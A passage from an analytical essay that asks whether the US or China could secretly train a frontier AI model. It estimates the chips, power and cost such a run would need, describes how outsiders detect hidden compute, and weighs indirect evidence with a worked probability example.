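The public waited almost 28 years to learn of Ellis's idea and about 20 years for IBM's account of differential cryptanalysis. With similar delays, an AI technique that an agency discovered in 2024 might stay secret until the 2040s or early 2050s. The lack of any disclosed lead in AI is therefore weak evidence against secret techniques, though it is better evidence against a secret industrial-scale programme, because large projects are harder to hide. Soviet intelligence knew about the American bomb effort before the Army had organised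 it.

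## Could a state be hiding a frontier model?

No secret state model has been confirmed. Whether one could exist depends partly on how large the project would have to be. A large state could now afford a single training run and possibly hide it, but the research that makes the run worth doing is a much larger effort.

### The case for a secret model

The best arguments come from researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They have tried to estimate how large a project could go unnoticed, though they don't claim that a secret model exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively hid it.

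A site of that size can do more than most people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He adds that public estimates had typically been too high.

A day later, backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that unmonitored computing clusters may soon become dangerous, or may already be. Several treaty proposals assume that governments can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, but if 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, much smaller clusters matter.

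States also have a record of hiding expensive technology. The CIA's Corona satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and the US government kept the programme officially secret until 1995. Gilbert Herrera, then the NSA's research director, told MeriTalk in 2024 that the agency's internal research covered AI and data science.

### The case against

People who have worked on AI inside the US government tend to argue against the idea that a state is hiding a frontier model. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, said in late 2025 that AI was probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost exclusively from the private sector. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he contrasts it with nuclear weapons and space travel, where companies may have done the work but the government paid. A government that pays for research can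 classify it from the start, but the AI companies raised their own money, hired their own researchers and own the results.

IGCC, a University of California research institute, cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024. The count shows that most people with recent experience building such models work in industry. It isn't direct evidence against secret models, because it can't include them.

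Buchanan advised the government to get each new version of Gemini or Claude into agencies' classified work faster, which would be an odd priority if the agencies already had something better. But by his own account he has never worked for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, so he might not have known about a closely held project.

Herrera was in a better position to know. In May 2023, in The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech*, he said that part of his directorate's job was to prevent technological surprise. Yet he also said AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected", and that he was only beginning to believe it could support science. These remarks, made six months after ChatGPT came out, suggest that his agency had not built such a system first. A year later he told MeriTalk that making a large language model had a high cost of entry.

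These remarks are decent evidence that the NSA had no secret equivalent of ChatGPT in 2022. They are much weaker evidence against a secret project started in 2024, perhaps prompted by the agency's surprise at ChatGPT. Vinh Nguyen's more recent judgement that the United States cannot replicate the technology is some evidence against such a project.

### What one training run takes

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend some time waiting for data and for each other, so it is reasonable to assume that a training run gets 40 percent of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

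A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). At that rating, the servers would need about 38 megawatts, about as much as 32,000 American homes use. Servers usually draw somewhat less than their rating, but cooling adds more than that difference. With Parshall's typical figures for both, the whole site would average about 46 megawatts.

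For the price, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give a figure that works out at about $45,000 per H100. The chips for the run would then cost about $1.3 billion, or a seventh of the $9 billion that American spy agencies wanted for chips in 2026. The same arithmetic gives the needs of smaller and larger runs:

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power for the servers | Cost of the chips |
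|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 megawatts | $130 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 380 megawatts | $13 billion |

Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and according to backslashN, an Anthropic researcher clarified that this figure includes post-training. A reply to the post points out that "most" allows exceptions. Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, may well have used more, so a secret model that rivals the best public one could need a budget closer to the bottom row.

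A state could also use fewer chips for longer. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, on generous assumptions about how efficiently the chips are used. But chips and training methods keep improving, so if a run takes too long, a rival who starts later with better ones will finish first.

Parshall uses the formula T = 1/(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) for the longest training run worth starting, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold, their growth rates, as natural logarithms, are 0.31 and 1.10. Even with no growth in spending, T is then 1/1.41 years, or about eight and a half months, so a two-year run would produce a model that was out of date by the time it was finished.

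The United States and China could afford any of these sums, and several smaller countries could afford the amount in the middle row. The price of a training run therefore doesn't make a secret state model unlikely.

### Research, methods, data and people

The final training run follows a long series of experiments. Developers don't know in advance which mixture of text, model design or training settings will work best, so they try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones on larger models, and discard many that stop working at larger scales. Berg and Ho note that these tests take time even when money is plentiful, and suggest this is one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected.

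Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses nine operations on experiments for every one in the final training run. A model whose final run took 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 10²⁷ FLOP in all, or about 79,000 H100s running for a year on roughly 100 megawatts. To stay at the frontier, the project would also have to continue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three things the public should be able to track, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

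Know-how affects the calculation even more. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic can train a frontier model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP because of methods it mostly doesn't publish. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a government team two years behind needs nine times as much computing for the same result, or about 260,000 chips instead of 29,000. Spies could narrow the gap by stealing methods. If they stole a finished frontier model instead, the state and the company would both have it.

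Data is another difficulty. Anyone can collect public text, but companies also pay experts to write problems and solutions. They also learn where their models fail from millions of customers, while a secret model would have few users to find its faults.

American agencies have a large private store of text in their intercepts, but the law makes it awkward to use. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) analyses guidance that the Director of National Intelligence's office issued in November 2024. Under this guidance, an agency that buys a finished model has not "collected" the training data, as long as it can't access the data in their original form. But if an agency trains a model on information covered by its surveillance rules, such as messages that identify Americans, it must apply those rules to the model too.

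The rules for handling information about Americans were written with filing systems in mind. The Pentagon's version lets agencies keep such information unreviewed for at most five years. Nobody can reliably remove one message from a trained model, so an agency might have to discard the whole model to comply. Each question an analyst typed into the model might also count as a search that needed a written justification. Before training on data from court-supervised surveillance, the agency would also have to consult the Justice Department.

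Feldman concludes that agencies will be unable to train or adapt models themselves until the rules change. This seems too strong, because the obstacle is the covered data, not the training. By November 2024, for example, classified networks had Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI had retrained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. A secret project could do the same on a larger scale with public text, but it would be competing with AI companies that have the same data, and it would make little use of the intercepts that are the agency's main advantage.

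The shortage of specialists may be easing. Anthropic writes that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, so a government team with a good commercial model might need fewer specialists than a company did in 2023. It would still need some people who had trained a frontier model before and could tell when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The NSA has been losing such people as well as competing for them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the agency had lost its chief AI officer, Nguyen, who was fired and whom Buchanan considered one of the best civil servants he had worked with.

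### How outsiders look for hidden computers

The search for hidden computing usually begins with chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, so a hidden project has to get its chips from a known maker.

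Analysts can therefore compare the number of chips produced with the number that known owners have. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and most of the rest to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could account for many of these, leaving about a million chips untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

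Chip records set only a loose limit on the size of a secret project. They can rule out one that needs several million chips, but they are much less reliable below about a million, and they are almost useless for detecting a cluster of 29,000 H100s, which is enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A million H100s could complete about 35 such runs in that time. The industry is also growing so fast that a small error in the records could hide a large cluster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a 10²⁶ run would need only about 1.5 percent of that.

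Counting chips by owner also doesn't show who uses them. Amazon runs classified data centres for American agencies, and such a count would list the chips in them under Amazon.

Satellite images are better at finding a particular site. A large data centre needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The limit comes from a single study, in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies have better images and may be able to detect smaller sites. A site for a 10²⁶ run would be about four times the 10-megawatt limit, so an analyst would probably recognise it as a data centre unless it was disguised.

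Electricity use can also help identify large sites. A power company can easily see a 10-megawatt load, but it can't tell from the load alone that it comes from AI. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use that much, and so do smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. Below 10 megawatts there are tens of thousands of candidate sites, and power use is much less helpful to an outsider.

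Parshall is more optimistic about detecting small sites. AI chips run day and night, while most businesses use less power after closing time. He calculates that meters on the American grid could pick out as few as 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, if nobody had disguised them. A power company in British Columbia did something similar to catch cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. It compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

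But that method requires the power company's records and the authority to inspect the site. It suits a government looking for a private operator. Journalists and foreign analysts looking for a government's own project won't get those records, so the 10-megawatt limit is more realistic for them.

Human sources may reveal a project that uses too few chips or too little power to be detected by those signs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and applicable to many kinds of claim. A small site employs fewer people and so leaves fewer traces, but a frontier project still needs researchers, and their former colleagues may notice that they have stopped publishing and won't say where they work.

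A human source can also reveal what the computers are doing, which the other methods leave open. A building with 40 megawatts of cooling might be training a language model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Parshall cites research that distinguishes training from ordinary use by how a site's power consumption varies over time. Scher and Thiergart expect such outside measurements to be unreliable when a state wants to mislead the observer. Even a correct reading would show only that a model was being trained, not whether it was any good.

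### The United States

The US government owns a computer big enough for a frontier training run. El Capitan, at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each with roughly the peak speed of an H100 at the precision used for training. At 40 percent of its peak speed, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 66 days.

The Department of Energy announced El Capitan, and it has topped the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. But its main work is classified simulation of nuclear weapons, so outsiders can find out how many processors it has without knowing what they run. In October 2025 the department also announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By the conversion Parshall uses, those chips would equal about 225,000 H100s.

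The department could therefore train a large model without a hidden building or a suspicious order for chips. It would have to take El Capitan away from its usual work for two months, and the weapons designers who had booked it would notice, although they have clearances and might say nothing. Two months would be enough for one training run but not for the year of experiments before it. There is no public evidence that the department has used El Capitan this way, and its laboratories' early interest in hosting commercial models suggests that they didn't have equally good ones of their own.

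Computing power is also plentiful outside the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably hold less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies own much of the rest and could rent some of it to an agency. The agency would also need people who can build a frontier model, and it might not be able to hire them.

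Some Americans have asked for the other extreme, an open national project. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build an AI with general human abilities. Berg and Ho considered a project that received the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year. They calculated that it could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027 and use 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption.

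A project of that size could hardly be kept secret. It would need more chips than Epoch AI counted in the world, and would take most of them from companies whose customers would notice. So a secret American project would have to do without the scale that makes people think of the Manhattan Project. It would be competing with companies that have far more computers, so it would need better ideas to beat them.

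### China

China has fewer chips to spare. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than 3 percent of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to the country. A team two years behind on methods would need almost a quarter of them to train an equally capable model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers want those chips, and some of their engineers would learn that the chips had gone elsewhere.

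Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 had, for example, the equivalent of a million H100 chips, Horinger would have the equivalent of 70,000 and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. The gap is good evidence against a Chinese project that outspends the American companies, but not against a single competitive run.

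The estimate also shows that foreign researchers can find a big Chinese site and judge its size, but they can't see who is using it. The line between state and company is less clear in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Beijing could ask a company to hold back its best model and give the security services access to it. This would be much cheaper than building a separate model, and outsiders might never learn of the request.

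The public record is less informative about China than about the United States. American officials talk to reporters about chip shortages, and Congress publishes parts of its intelligence bills. China has no comparable debate, so silence about a secret project there is little evidence that none exists. The best evidence against a hidden Chinese lead is China's chip shortage and the effort Chinese companies reportedly put into copying American models.

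### How much indirect evidence is worth

Nobody outside government can inspect the secret networks, so most of the evidence is indirect. It includes the agencies' chip shortage in spring 2026, the NSA's continued use of Mythos, and its wish for access to all the models, which Defense One reported. All of this would be less likely if the NSA had a better model of its own, but still possible.

Probability theory offers a way to weigh such evidence, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose someone initially sees a 5 percent chance that the United States has a secret frontier model. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit this belief, 50 have a secret model and 950 don't. Suppose also that agencies would behave as they did in 2026 in half of the worlds without a secret model, but in only a tenth of the worlds with one. That behavior is then one fifth as likely if the model exists as if it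 doesn't.

The observed behaviour occurs in 475 of the 950 worlds without a secret model and in 5 of the 50 with one. So 5 of the 480 worlds that match the evidence have a secret model, or about 1 percent. A quicker way is to multiply the starting odds of 5 to 95 by one fifth, because the behaviour is one fifth as likely in worlds with a secret model, which gives 1 to 95.

The result depends heavily on both inputs:

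| Starting probability | Evidence one fifth as likely if the model exists | Evidence four fifths as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Any starting probability that a state is hiding a frontier model is hard to justify. Forecasters surveyed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave a 4 percent chance that a government laboratory would do all the work on the first American system to speed up AI research tenfold. That is a different question, because a secret model needn't be the first or do that much, but the answer suggests that well-informed people start with a fairly low number.

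Some of this evidence also overlaps. The NSA turned to Mythos partly because it lacked chips for ChatGPT, so the use of Mythos adds much less once the chip shortage is known. Treating the shortage, the use of Mythos and the wish for access as three separate signs, and dividing the odds by five for each, would count some evidence more than once and lower the probability too far, from 5 percent to about 0.04 percent.

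For China, there is little evidence either way, so the available evidence might be half as likely if a secret model exists than if none does. That would lower a starting probability of 5 percent only to about 2.6 percent.

### Compartments and deception

The strongest objection to this reasoning is that the people who complain about old models may not know about a newer one. American officials divide their most sensitive programmes into compartments, and even someone with a top secret clearance can enter one only if they are on its list of approved people. A hundred people could therefore be using a better model while thousands of NSA analysts, unaware of it, waited for last year's ChatGPT.

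If so, the shortage is almost as likely with a secret model as without one, and the estimate falls only from 5 percent to 4, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The objection is strong against evidence about what ordinary analysts have, but weaker against evidence about hardware and staff. Officials can restrict who knows what 79,000 chips are for, but they still have to obtain them, power them and find people who can use them.

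Compartments also make a model less useful. If only a hundred people may know it exists, it can't help the thousands of analysts who have too much to read. It could still look for flaws in foreign networks or work on codes, where a small team can use the results and hide their origin. Such narrow uses make a secret model more plausible, but an agency could often adapt a company's model for them at a fraction of the cost.

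A more radical objection is that officials might be pretending to lack good models so that China underestimates them. They have misled rivals about other weapons. But to support this story, they would have had to ask Congress for billions of dollars' worth of chips and let newspapers report an embarrassing failure. It would be simpler to say nothing, as agencies normally do.

A person who thinks officials would fake every sign of weakness has to treat those signs as equally likely with or without a secret model, so the signs can neither raise nor lower the 5 percent estimate. To go above 5 percent, that person would need evidence that is more likely if a secret model exists, such as a delivery of 30,000 chips that no known programme could explain.
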